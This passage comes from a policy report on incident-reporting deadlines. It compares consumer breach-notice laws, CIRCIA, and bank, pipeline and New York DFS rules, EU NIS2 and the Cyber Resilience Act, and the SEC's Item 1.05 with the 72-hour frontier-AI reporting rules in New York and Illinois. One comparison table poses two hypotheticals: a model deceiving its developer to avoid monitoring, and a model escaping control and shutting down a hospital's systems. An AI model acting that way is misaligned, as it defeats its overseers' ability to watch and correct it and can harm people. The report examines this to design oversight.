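| Notice for encrypted data if the thief can decrypt it | −11.5% | 0.030 |
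| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.9% | 0.011 |

The 9.3% fall is the best published evidence that a fixed deadline helps, but it is weak. Its mismatch is about four times the next largest in the table. Kesari calls the match for time limits strong, but also writes that an excellent match is essential for drawing conclusions from this method. States also tend to change several provisions at once. Washington's 2020 law shortened the deadline, widened the definition of personal information and added to what notices must contain, so it is difficult to attribute an effect to any one change. Kesari compared having any limit with having none, so his figure can't show whether 30 days is better than 60.

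Other researchers reached different conclusions. Kesari notes that Sullivan and Maniff's regression on data up to 2015 found that time limits were associated with more identity theft. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, studied 2003 to 2018 and found no fall in the number of breaches, their size or the later misuse of data. They found no effect for any type of firm, breach or law, and their estimates were precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. Kesari avoided the kind of model they used because it can give biased results when states adopt laws in different years.

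All of these studies have data problems. Only a fraction of identity thefts lead to complaints, and a breach notice can prompt a victim to complain. Breach counts are also misleading because notice laws reveal breaches that companies would once have kept quiet, so Romanosky and colleagues did not use them. On balance, the laws probably had a small effect on identity theft, if any, and the separate effect of a deadline is unknown.

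### Notices that people ignore

The letters work only if people act on them, and many don't. Romanosky and colleagues cite an FTC study in which 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach notification letters. When a breach at ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data, affected 163,000 people, fewer than 10% of them accepted free credit monitoring. According to Kesari, between 9% and 30% of people usually accept such offers. In one survey, 47% of respondents reported accepting free or subsidised monitoring, but people may well exaggerate how careful they have been.

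Ignoring a breach notice can be sensible, because card companies usually refund fraudulent charges and most leaked records never lead to a theft. The legal scholar Fred Cate, whom Romanosky and colleagues quote, argued that notices do too little if breaches cause real harm and are an unnecessary cost if they don't. He also warned that people who receive too many notices would stop paying attention, which would fit the short-lived effect that Romanosky and colleagues found.

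People now receive far more data breach notices than they used to. In the year to July 2024, companies sent 11.6 million notices to residents of Washington, a state of about eight million people, compared with the previous record of 6.5 million. Comcast's breach alone accounted for 3.1 million. Someone who gets a third letter in a year has little reason to think it matters more than the first two.

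Kesari found that identity theft reports rose by about 5% in states that required companies to send notices even when they judged the risk to be low. This may be because people who receive many pointless letters overlook the important ones. Kesari prefers another explanation, that companies have a reason to investigate carefully and protect their data in advance if they can avoid sending a notice by showing low risk. Nobody has tested which explanation is right.

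Breach notice letters are easier to ignore because of what they leave out. A 2007 study from a law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, found that very few letters told people which of their data had leaked or gave them a contact for help. States have since added their own requirements, and notices in Washington State must now include how long the data was at risk. In 2024, Washington still didn't require companies to write notices in any language except English, although about 8% of its households speak English less than "very well".

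A shorter deadline could make this worse. A company that writes to victims on day 10 may not know which data the thief took, so it either sends a vague letter or has to send a second one. Kesari suggests automatically enrolling victims in identity theft protection and letting them opt out, so that their protection depends less on how they respond to the letter. Only six states require companies to offer even free credit monitoring.

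### Whether notices make companies more careful

Supporters of the laws reply that a notice can be useful even if nobody reads it, because the expense and embarrassment of sending notices give companies a reason to spend more on security. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024), a review of the reasons for these laws, cites the Berkeley clinic's work with chief security officers as evidence that American organisations paid more attention to security once the laws were in force.

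*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* supports this with company records. It compares firms before and after their states adopted notice laws and finds significantly fewer breaches afterwards, especially at firms that relied heavily on sensitive customer data. This conflicts with Greenwood and Vaaler, who found no effect on breach counts. Firms under the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. These changes are more persuasive evidence than the breach counts because they don't depend on how many breaches companies disclose.

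There is much less evidence that companies lose customers after a breach. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) says notice laws are supposed to work mainly through companies' wish to protect their reputation and sales, but calls the question of whether the laws work "far from settled". The owner of TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach of more than 47 million customer records, and a year later its quarterly profits were up 47%. Share prices fall on the day a breach is announced, by about 0.6% in one study, but soon recover.

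Companies also don't pay for most of the harm in some large breaches. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu, 2026) used national crime surveys to estimate victims' losses from identity theft, including lost time and medical bills. It found that identity theft rose one to two months after very large breaches. Even its low estimate of victims' losses was 5 times the settlement that the payments company Heartland paid over its 2009 breach, and 16 times what the retailer Target paid over its 2013 breach. The credit agency Equifax is a partial exception, with a settlement of up to $700 million over its 2017 breach, compared with estimated victims' losses of $264 million to $1.72 billion.

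Most states exempt encrypted data from notice requirements, which gives companies a more direct reason to protect it. Some states still require notice if the thief also takes the encryption key. The California legislators who added this rule expected it to produce few extra notices, but hoped it would lead more companies to encrypt their data. In Kesari's results, this rule was associated with a larger fall in identity theft reports than any other provision, including deadlines.

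## Cyber incident reports to governments

Unlike US breach notice laws, cyber incident rules send reports mainly to government agencies, which can help the victim, warn other likely targets and look for the attackers. These rules are also more like the AI deadlines. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing an incident had occurred, and New York and Illinois later set the same deadline for frontier AI developers. By late 2026 nobody had been required to file a report under the federal law, so the evidence on how short deadlines work comes from older and narrower rules.

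### What CIRCIA requires

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) connects the law with the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers entered federal agencies through an update to the company's network software, and the Colonial Pipeline attack, in which ransomware led the company to shut down a major fuel pipeline. Before the law, the government mostly relied on victims to report attacks voluntarily.

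A company that the law covers must report an incident to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. If the company pays a ransom, it must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was too minor to report by itself. It must then "promptly" send any substantial new information until it tells CISA that the incident is over and resolved. Follow-up reports are optional under the state AI laws.

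Congress left most of the detail to CISA, which published a proposed rule in April 2024. Under the proposal, a company would have to report a cyber incident that led to any of the following:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in its systems
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its business or its ability to deliver goods and services
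- unauthorised access through a supplier, such as a cloud provider

CIRCIA sets no fixed fine for a late or missing report. CISA can ask a company for information, then issue a subpoena, and then have the Attorney General enforce it in court. It can also refer federal contractors to officials who can bar them from government work. Reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and regulators can't base enforcement on their contents. In *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026), security executive Frank Balonis pointed out that this doesn't protect a company from enforcement over the underlying incident.

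When a report concerns an ongoing threat, CISA must also review it immediately and share ways to defend against the attack. The state AI laws don't direct any agency to warn other developers, so the case for a 72-hour deadline is stronger in CIRCIA than in the AI laws that set the same deadline.

### When a belief becomes reasonable

CISA's proposal includes the most detailed official reading of "reasonably believes", the phrase that also starts the clock in New York and Illinois. CISA didn't define it, because the answer depends on the facts, but it gave guidance on three points:

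- A company may do some preliminary analysis before the clock starts, for example to rule out a harmless cause. This should usually take hours, not days.
- Technical experts will generally form the belief. The clock doesn't wait for an executive to agree.
- Reasonable belief is a much lower bar than confirmation. Several companies and trade groups had asked CISA to treat the two as the same, and it refused.

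A company has a reasonable belief as soon as a ransom note appears on locked screens. The start is harder to determine in the earlier example, where an engineer notices strange traffic on day 40 but the company doesn't understand the attack until day 55. On CISA's reading, the reporting period would probably start within a day or so of the engineer's discovery, provided the traffic pointed to a serious intrusion.

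A New York or Illinois court wouldn't have to follow CISA, but a frontier developer would find it awkward to argue that the same words mean something looser in a state law. The guidance on experts also suggests whose knowledge counts, and the answer is much the same as the one European regulators gave Twitter and Booking.com. The developer's best counterargument is that its question is harder, because an engineer can tell within hours that someone has broken into a network but may need weeks to find out whether a stolen model contributed to somebody's injury.

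### How many reports CISA expected

CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover 316,244 organisations. It could only guess how many would suffer a reportable incident each year, so it gave a range.

| | Low | Main estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered organisations filing an incident report each year | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Reports of all kinds in 2026 | 9,681 | 25,507 | 57,149 |
| Reports of all kinds, 2026 to 2033 | 83,760 | 210,525 | 463,850 |

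The main estimate for 2026 is about 70 reports a day, compared with the 443 breach notifications a day that European authorities receive under the GDPR. About a third of CISA's total would be follow-up reports.

The range is wide because CISA had little data. For ransom payments, it took the number of ransomware complaints that critical infrastructure organisations made to the FBI, 649 in 2021 and 870 in 2022, and extended the line through those two points to 2033. It assumed that every victim paid, which makes the estimate too high, but it also acknowledged that many attacks never lead to a complaint, which makes the estimate too low. Nobody knows whether these errors cancel out.

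CISA estimated that the rule would cost $2.6 billion between 2023 and 2033, with $1.4 billion falling on industry and $1.2 billion on the government. It expected an incident report to take three hours and a follow-up 7.5 hours, for a total of $79 million, or about 6% of industry's costs. About three quarters of industry's costs would come from reading the rule, including $432 million for nearly 13 million organisations to work out that it doesn't apply to them.

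The state AI laws largely avoid this cost because a company knows whether it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and only a few have.

### Why the final rule is late

CIRCIA gave CISA 18 months from the proposal to issue a final rule, so the rule was due in October 2025. In August 2025 the government moved the date to May 2026, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). A CISA official told CyberScoop that the extra time would let the agency consider reducing the burden on industry and aligning the rule with other agencies' requirements.

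CISA also missed the May date. A shutdown of its parent department disrupted the schedule, and the agency held public meetings on the proposal in June. In July the government set a new target of September. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and it was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

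The White House review can take up to 90 days, and a major rule can't take effect until 60 days after publication. Even if the White House had cleared the rule on 11 November, the federal deadline would have taken effect after the New York and Illinois AI deadlines, which begin on 1 January 2027.

The text under review isn't public. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a post by the law firm Wiley, listed the rule's scope, the reporting timelines and the contents of reports among the matters companies might still raise with the White House. The statute sets the 72-hour deadline, so CISA can't lengthen it. CISA can only change who has to report, what counts as an incident and how much the first report must contain.

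### Whether frontier developers would have to report

The 2024 proposal would almost certainly cover the large frontier developers. It applies to any organisation in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology, that exceeds the federal size limit for a small business. For a software company, that limit is generally tens of millions of dollars in annual revenue, far less than a large frontier developer has. The proposal would also cover a smaller developer that knowingly supplied its models to the federal government, even through a reseller.

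Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), lawyers who summarised the June meetings in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, note that the final rule may not settle whether CIRCIA covers companies outside the United States, including AI developers. Many people at the meetings asked CISA to drop the size test. If CISA did, developers would be covered mainly through their government customers, their defence contracts or the kind of software they sell.

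CIRCIA covers harm to the reporting company's own systems, whereas the state AI laws cover harm that a model causes or signs that it might cause harm.

| Event | CIRCIA, as proposed | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt | Developer reports | No report |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, but no system is compromised | Probably no report | Developer reports if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
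| A model escapes its developer's control and shuts down a large hospital's systems, and a patient dies | Hospital reports; developer reports only if its own systems suffered too | Developer reports |

In the earlier example, the developer notices the theft on 3 March. If it realises that day what has happened, it would have to tell CISA by 6 March, compared with 8 March under the EU Code and 13 May in New York and Illinois.

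CIRCIA could fill one of the widest gaps in the state AI laws, though Congress didn't write it for that purpose. However, the report would go to cybersecurity specialists, who could help trace whoever stole a model but might not be able to judge what the model can do. CIRCIA's report form also wouldn't include a question about that.

### Banks, pipelines and local governments

Some sectors already have federal deadlines shorter than 72 hours. Since 2022 a bank has had to notify its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer incident has occurred, meaning one that has materially disrupted its services or is reasonably likely to. An email or a phone call is enough, and the rule doesn't specify what the notice must contain. The regulators expected only about 150 notices a year.

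Bank regulators first proposed to start the 36 hours when a bank believed "in good faith" that an incident had occurred. After banks objected, the regulators changed the start in the final rule to when the bank determined that one had occurred. The bank deadline is half as long as CIRCIA's, but the clock can start later. A bank that took two days to reach a determination would have to report within 84 hours of its first suspicion, while a company that reached a reasonable belief within six hours would have to tell CISA within 78.

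Pipeline operators must report an incident to CISA within 24 hours of identifying it. The Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security, imposed the duty by emergency directive soon after the Colonial Pipeline attack in May 2021. It originally allowed 12 hours and doubled the limit a year later, a rare example of regulators lengthening a cyber deadline after some experience with it. The limit is still a third of CIRCIA's 72 hours.

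New York State applied CIRCIA's deadlines to its local governments in 2025. A city, county, school district or public authority must report an incident to the state's homeland security and emergency services division within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Within 30 days of paying, it must also explain why it paid. The proposed CIRCIA rule would cover only local governments with at least 50,000 people and school districts with at least 1,000 students, so a city of 60,000 would report to both the state and the federal government, while a village of 3,000 would report only to the state.

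Short deadlines are hardest to meet for small places like that village, which may have one part-time technician. The state can offer them help, which gives them a reason to report incidents. Frontier developers don't have this reason, because their engineers are better than those at any state agency.

### How New York's financial regulator treats late notices

DFS, which will run New York's AI reporting office, has more experience with a 72-hour rule than most American regulators. Since 2017 its cybersecurity regulation has required banks, insurers and other firms with a DFS licence to report certain incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Amendments in 2023 added the 24-hour deadline for reporting extortion payments and a requirement to explain them in writing within 30 days.

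DFS has penalised firms that reported late or not at all:

| Firm | Settlement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Residential Mortgage Services, a mortgage lender | $1.5 million, March 2021 | DFS examiners found a 2019 email breach that the company hadn't reported |
| National Securities Corporation, a broker | $3 million, April 2021 | The firm suffered four incidents and failed to report two of them on time |
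| Healthplex, a dental insurance administrator | $2 million, August 2025 | The company told DFS about a phishing attack more than four months afterwards |

The settlements show that DFS is willing to treat a missing notice as a violation years after the event. Healthplex settled nearly four years after its breach. The penalty for late notice alone is unclear, because DFS also found weak security in each case, such as missing multi-factor authentication.

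DFS learned of the mortgage lender's breach while examining the company's files, as it routinely does with firms that need a DFS licence. Frontier developers don't need one, so DFS's AI office will have fewer ways to find unreported incidents. The state Attorney General, not DFS, will bring any lawsuit. DFS's record of catching firms that don't report may therefore not carry over to AI.

In June 2021 the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) published guidance on preventing ransomware that drew on 74 attacks regulated firms had reported in the 17 months from January 2020. DFS found that the attackers had mostly used the same few methods, and told firms which controls would have stopped them. A regulator can do this only with enough reports to compare, and DFS is unlikely to receive that many reports of critical safety incidents from frontier developers in a similar period.

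### Dozens of overlapping duties

CIRCIA created a council of federal agencies to sort out the overlap between reporting rules. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security, which chairs the council, reported to Congress that 22 federal agencies administered 45 cyber incident reporting requirements, with seven more proposed. State laws imposed additional requirements.

The differences often follow from each rule's purpose, with national security rules setting shorter deadlines than consumer protection rules. The department didn't try to merge them. It proposed common terms that each agency could adopt:

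- a model definition of a reportable incident, including incidents that could reasonably lead to serious harm while the company is still investigating
- an initial report within 72 hours of reasonable belief, or sooner if the incident disrupts vital services
- a common reporting form
- updates when a company has significant new information

CISA used most of the common form in its proposal, but its definition of an incident is narrower than the model definition because it counts only harm that has occurred. The state AI laws also count only harm that has occurred, except in their deception category. If the model definition applied to frontier AI, a developer would have to report a theft of weights while it was still investigating what the thief intended.

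Formal agreement hasn't reduced the number of reports. Suppose that, after the CIRCIA rule has taken effect, a New York bank licensed by DFS and supervised by the Federal Reserve finds a ransom note at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The bank immediately determines that the incident is serious.

| Deadline | Report |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9 p.m. | Notice to the Federal Reserve |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Incident reports to DFS and CISA |
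| 24 hours after any ransom payment | Payment reports to DFS and CISA |
| 30 days after any ransom payment | Explanation to DFS |

The bank may also owe letters to its customers and, if it has public shareholders, a disclosure to investors.

CIRCIA exempts a company from reporting to CISA if it must give another federal agency substantially similar information on a substantially similar timescale, and the two agencies have an agreement to share it. Fein and colleagues point out that CISA didn't name any existing requirement that would qualify in its proposal. The bank rule probably wouldn't qualify because it doesn't specify what a notice must contain, and HIPAA wouldn't because it allows up to 60 days. A report to DFS can't qualify because DFS is a state agency.

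*Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026) describes a coming 72-hour reporting rule for federal contractors that hold sensitive government information. Utilities also face overlapping requirements. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a consultant's account of a panel held by Congress's audit office, they may have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

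### Whether short deadlines produce useful reports

Industry's main argument against short deadlines is that reporting takes a company's best engineers away from removing the intruder in the first three days of an attack. The reports would also be mostly guesses, because nobody yet knows what happened. Companies at the June meetings also argued that a broad definition of an incident would overwhelm CISA with low-value reports, and that a government database of their unrepaired weaknesses would attract hackers.

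CISA concedes in its proposal that early reporting can interfere with a company's response and that some early conclusions will prove wrong. It therefore allows companies to write "unknown at this time" in many fields and fill them in later through follow-up reports. A company may also withdraw a report if the incident turns out not to qualify. When companies criticised the 72-hour deadline at the meetings, officials again pointed to the follow-up reports.

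That answers the complaint about missing facts, but only partly answers the one about time. CISA's proposed form asks about the affected systems, the weaknesses exploited, the company's defences, the attackers' methods and the company's response. It also requires samples of any malicious software the company has. The three-hour estimate looks low for that much information. CISA also valued the time at about $86 an hour, an average wage cost, although an incident responder's time is worth far more during an attack than in an ordinary week. Fein and colleagues thought the agency might keep the fast deadline but ask for less in the first report, which would be the sensible compromise.

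The two sides disagree about the danger of too many reports. CISA wrote that it was less worried about receiving too many than too few, because it has to compare reports from many victims to recognise a single campaign, and software can help to sort them. The GDPR's record gives some reason to doubt this, since European authorities with years of practice now want fewer notifications. But a regulator learns almost nothing from a report that a customer list was sent to the wrong address, while one more report of the same malware can show that an attack is spreading.

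The argument that reporting diverts engineers is weaker for frontier AI. After a brief conversation with the engineers, a lawyer can write the few lines that the state laws require, and a developer with $500 million in revenue can spare someone to do it. However, CISA's form would include the date of detection, which the AI laws do not require.

### The EU's reports in stages

The EU balances speed and detail by requiring reports in stages. NIS2, a 2022 directive, covers operators of essential and important services such as energy, transport, health and cloud computing. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation, covers manufacturers of hardware and software, whose reporting duties start on 11 September 2026. Under both laws, the first two deadlines run from when the organisation becomes aware of the problem.

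| Stage | NIS2: significant incident | Cyber Resilience Act: severe incident affecting a product's security | Cyber Resilience Act: weakness that attackers are exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Fuller notice | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | One month after the fuller notice | One month after the fuller notice | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |

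The early warning under NIS2 can be very short. The organisation has to indicate, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. By 72 hours it must add a first assessment of the severity and impact, along with any technical traces of the attack. It does not have to give the cause until the final report. The authority should respond to the early warning within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, if the organisation asks, advice.

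Staged reporting works better in emergencies than a single deadline, because an authority can act on a one-line warning and the company doesn't have to choose between reporting early and reporting accurately. The drawback is that the company has to file three reports instead of one, and if it learns of an incident on a Friday evening, the first is due by Saturday evening.

The EU's Code of Practice for AI models borrows the final report from cyber incident rules but not the short early warning, and its first report must be detailed. If a model's weights were stolen, a warning within 24 hours would be more useful to other developers than a full account five days later. The Cyber Resilience Act might require such a warning in some cases, because a developer that sells software for customers to install would probably count as a manufacturer. A company that offers its model only through a website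 is less likely to count as one.

There isn't much evidence yet on how well organisations follow the staged deadlines. Member states had to write NIS2 into national law by October 2024, and in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of them that they hadn't fully done so.

### How many incidents go unreported

Most American companies can still choose whether to report an attack to the federal government. Federal civilian agencies must report to CISA, as must some pipeline, rail and electricity companies under other rules, though Mascellino describes the agencies as the only organisations currently required to do so. In November 2026 CISA introduced a more detailed form and encouraged other organisations to use it voluntarily.

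The best evidence on how many victims don't report attacks comes from an FBI operation against Hive, a ransomware gang. From July 2022 until January 2023, the FBI had secret access to Hive's computers and could see whom it was attacking. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that only about 20% of the victims had reported to law enforcement. This figure is more reliable than a survey because the FBI didn't depend on companies to admit they had been attacked. But it covers only one gang, and victims in other countries may have told their own police without the FBI knowing.

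Not reporting attacks hurt some companies. The FBI was collecting keys that could unlock the files of the Hive ransomware group's victims and giving them to those victims. It found many victims itself, but reports from companies would have made this easier.

A legal duty to report probably helps, but some incidents still go unreported. A study by Neprash and colleagues of ransomware attacks on American health care organisations found 78% of the known attacks in the federal database. That is roughly four times the share in the Hive case, but the comparison overstates how well the health rule works. The researchers built their list partly from official records, so it couldn't include attacks that nobody disclosed anywhere.

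Defence contractors have for years had to report cyber incidents to the Defense Department within 72 hours, but only about 0.7% of them do so in a given year, according to the figure that CISA used in its estimates. CISA assumed that 5% of the organisations under CIRCIA would file an incident report each year, about seven times that rate. Part of the gap exists because the contractors' rule covers a narrower set of incidents. The rest could be because CISA's forecast is too high or because many contractors aren't reporting. The Defense Department would need information from the attackers' side, like the FBI's, to tell which.

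## The SEC's four-business-day rule

Government agencies keep most cyber incident reports confidential, but a company with shares traded on the US stock market must also announce its most serious incidents publicly. The SEC, which regulates that market, adopted this rule in July 2023. Larger companies had to comply from 18 December 2023 and smaller ones from 15 June 2024, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a data vendor's guide.

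The company discloses the incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which companies use to report important events between regular financial reports. The filing must cover the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact or reasonably likely impact. If the company doesn't know some of this yet, it must say so in the filing and add an amendment within four business days of finding out. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity* notes that companies should leave out technical details that would hamper the repair.

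### A clock that the company starts

The four business days start when the company decides that the incident is material. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the overall picture of the company. In *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, Gerding (2024), then head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, told companies to weigh harm to their reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness, and the chance of lawsuits or investigations, as well as financial effects.

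The SEC chose this starting point because a company usually can't judge materiality on the day it discovers an incident. To stop companies from putting off the decision, the rule requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay" after discovery, but it doesn't set a number of days. In the earlier example, an engineer notices strange traffic on day 40 and the company understands the attack on day 55. If managers learned on day 45 that the intruder had taken the whole customer database, they probably knew enough to decide then, and an announcement four business days after day 55 would be hard to defend. If the traffic stayed unexplained until day 55, the same announcement would be on time.

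Outsiders can rarely tell these two cases apart. The data vendor edgar.tools' *Cybersecurity Disclosures* lists 71 filings under Item 1.05 up to 15 June 2026, including amendments, and only 12 of them give the date of the decision. Of those 12, nine (75%) met the deadline and three were late by the companies' own dates. edgar.tools calls this strong compliance, but companies that had missed the deadline had good reason to leave the date out.

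### The national security delay

A company can postpone its announcement if the US Attorney General determines that announcing the incident would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and notifies the SEC. The first delay can last up to 30 days, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures*, and a final extension up to 60. The consulting firm Protiviti notes that asking for a delay doesn't extend the deadline. The company therefore has to contact the Justice Department, make its case and get an answer within four business days, while still dealing with the attack.

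The Justice Department twice allowed AT&T to delay disclosure before the company announced on 12 July 2024 that hackers had stolen call and text records of nearly all its customers.

### How the SEC corrected over-reporting

At first, companies filed more than the rule required. Nine of the first 11 companies to file, up to 28 March 2024, did not identify any material impact, according to figures from the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton reported in Morrison's *Form 8-K Item 1.05 Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends* (2024). Many filings in the first five months stated that the company had not yet determined whether the incident was material, according to Paul, Weiss' *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Reporting Requirements for Cyber Incidents* (2024). Those companies had no duty to file yet, because the four-business-day deadline starts only when a company determines that an incident is material.

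Companies that filed at once were probably being careful, since they couldn't be accused of filing late and an announcement with almost no information did them little harm. But investors who saw a filing titled "Material Cybersecurity Incidents" could no longer assume that the incident was material.

On 21 May 2024, Gerding asked companies to keep Item 1.05 for incidents they had determined were material. He encouraged them to disclose other incidents under another item, such as Item 8.01, which companies use for voluntary announcements of any kind. A company that did so still had to decide on materiality without unreasonable delay, and to file again under Item 1.05 if the incident turned out to be material. If an incident was obviously serious but its impact was still unknown, the company should use Item 1.05 immediately and report the impact later.

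Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) counted the filings before and after the statement.

| | 18 December 2023 to 21 May 2024 | 22 May to 31 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies filing under Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Of these, companies that identified a material impact in the first filing | 2 | 5 |
| Companies filing under Item 8.01 | 6 (from 1 January) | 28 |

The number of companies using Item 1.05 fell by almost half, even though the second period was two months longer and smaller companies had to comply for most of it. The share that identified a material impact rose from 12% to 56%. The number of companies is small, but the change is too large and sudden to be chance.

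Gerding's statement had no legal force, but it gave cautious companies another place to file, so they could follow his advice and still disclose incidents. Three days later the SEC's staff began reviewing Item 1.05 filings, and by 26 July they had sent companies 14 letters questioning those filings. The two measures came too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

At first the correction changed which item companies filed under without reducing the rate of disclosure. In the second period 34 companies disclosed an incident, compared with 23 in the first, which is between four and five a month in both periods. The 34 includes three companies that filed under Item 8.01 and later under Item 1.05, each counted once.

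Voluntary disclosure seems to have slowed since then. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) summarises a Debevoise count from May 2026 of 29 companies under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01. The count can't start in December 2023, as the article states, because Debevoise had already found 26 companies by early 2025. The list from edgar.tools shows 17 first filings before Gerding's statement and 29 in the two years after it, so the new count almost certainly covers only those two years. If so, about 22 companies used Item 8.01 between January 2025 and May 2026, compared with 28 in the last seven months of 2024. The monthly rate of voluntary filings therefore fell by about two thirds, while mandatory filings held steady at a little over one a month.

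Companies may have become less willing to announce incidents voluntarily. Law firms also count disclosures differently, so small changes in the totals are unreliable. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that 26 companies disclosed incidents under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05 from April 2024. Other companies mention incidents only in their quarterly or annual reports, according to Hunton's *An Update on SEC Cybersecurity Reporting*.

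### What the SEC's staff wanted in a filing

The staff's letters also covered the content of companies' filings. In the first, sent in January 2024, the staff asked V.F. Corporation, a clothing company, to describe all the material effects of an attack, not just the financial ones. Two weeks later, V.F. amended its filing to add detail about the incident but reported no further material effects.

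The staff's longest disagreement was with AT&T, which had filed under Item 1.05 without determining whether the theft was reasonably likely to affect its finances. When the staff asked why, AT&T argued that an incident could be material without having any material impact to report. The staff disagreed. Their view makes the rule easier to apply, because a company that can't name an effect shouldn't use Item 1.05. But AT&T had a point, since an investor might well want to know that a phone company had lost nearly all its customers' call records, even before anyone could estimate the cost.

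First filings often contain little detail. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found that companies reported quickly but were unwilling to go beyond the minimum. Of the 20 companies in Debevoise's review that reported that data had been accessed or stolen, only six described the data in the first filing, and another nine did so in an amendment. Early information can also be wrong. One company blamed a foreign government and later had to correct this to a criminal group.

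### From discovery to announcement

Companies have filed much sooner than the rule requires. In Debevoise's sample of 26 companies, the median time from detecting an incident to announcing it was 4.5 business days, and the average was 7.88. Nearly half filed within four business days of detection, although the rule's deadline does not run from detection.

| Companies | Average business days from detection to filing |
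|---|---|
| First 11 (to 28 March 2024) | 5.45 |
| Next 15 (to early 2025), calculated from the two averages | About 9.7 |
| All 26 | 7.88 |

The slowdown is consistent with companies no longer filing before they decide whether an incident is material. Debevoise advises most companies to be cautious about disclosing early in an investigation. So the SEC's correction made the filings more meaningful, but probably also later.

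Even so, the listed companies look far quicker than the health care organisations that Neprash and colleagues studied. Most of those organisations' reports came more than 60 days after the attack, although that count includes the time before discovery. The companies that file with the SEC are also an unusual group. About 65% of them reported a disruption to their operations, which customers and journalists would have noticed anyway, so those companies had little to gain by waiting. A company whose data is stolen without any disruption has more time to decide whether the theft is material, and if it decides that it isn't, nobody may ever learn how long the decision took.

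### How share prices respond

The rule is based on the premise that these incidents matter to investors. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) tested this on 54 Item 1.05 filings from 36 companies, up to November 2025. The study measured each company's share price from the day before the filing to five trading days after it.

| Group | Average change in share price |
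|---|---|
| All filings | −3.07% |
| Companies worth less than $2 billion | −7.49% |
| Larger companies | +0.43% |
| Technology companies | −2.88% |
| Companies in other industries | −3.25% |

The gap is statistically significant between small and larger companies but not between technology and other companies. edgar.tools found a median fall of 2.4% over the same five days, and a fall after about two thirds of filings.

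Block didn't subtract overall market movements. He also treated each filing as a separate incident, although edgar.tools lists several as amendments, including two of UnitedHealth's three. Amendments mostly contain old news, so including them probably makes the reaction to a first announcement look weaker than it was.

On average, investors didn't mark down the shares of larger companies. Either the market expected a big company to absorb the loss, or many of these incidents were never material, as the SEC's staff suspected. For small companies, the filings do seem to contain real news, though some of those companies may have been in trouble already.

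### Penalties for misleading statements

As of May 2026, the SEC had not penalised any company for a late Item 1.05 filing, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. The SEC's cyber disclosure cases have concerned misleading statements about incidents that happened before the rule existed.

The clearest case is Flagstar, a bank that was attacked in January 2021. On 25 January it announced that it had "no evidence of unauthorized access to customer information", although it had learned the day before that the attackers had taken customers' names, social security numbers and account details. It corrected the announcement on 9 February. In December 2024 Flagstar paid $3.5 million to settle with the SEC, without admitting or denying its findings. The SEC also found that the people responsible for disclosure had received regular updates on the attack, but that Flagstar had no guidance on who should judge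 materiality or how.

Two months earlier, the SEC had settled with Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast over misleading disclosures about how the SolarWinds attack had affected them. Check Point paid $995,000 and Mimecast $990,000, according to RiskTemplate's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rule* (2026). Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented and questioned whether Item 1.05 disclosures were effective.

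ComplianceHub.Wiki expects a case over late filing in 2026 or 2027 and treats the SEC's lawsuit against SolarWinds as a precedent. The lawsuit is a poor precedent because a judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024 and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

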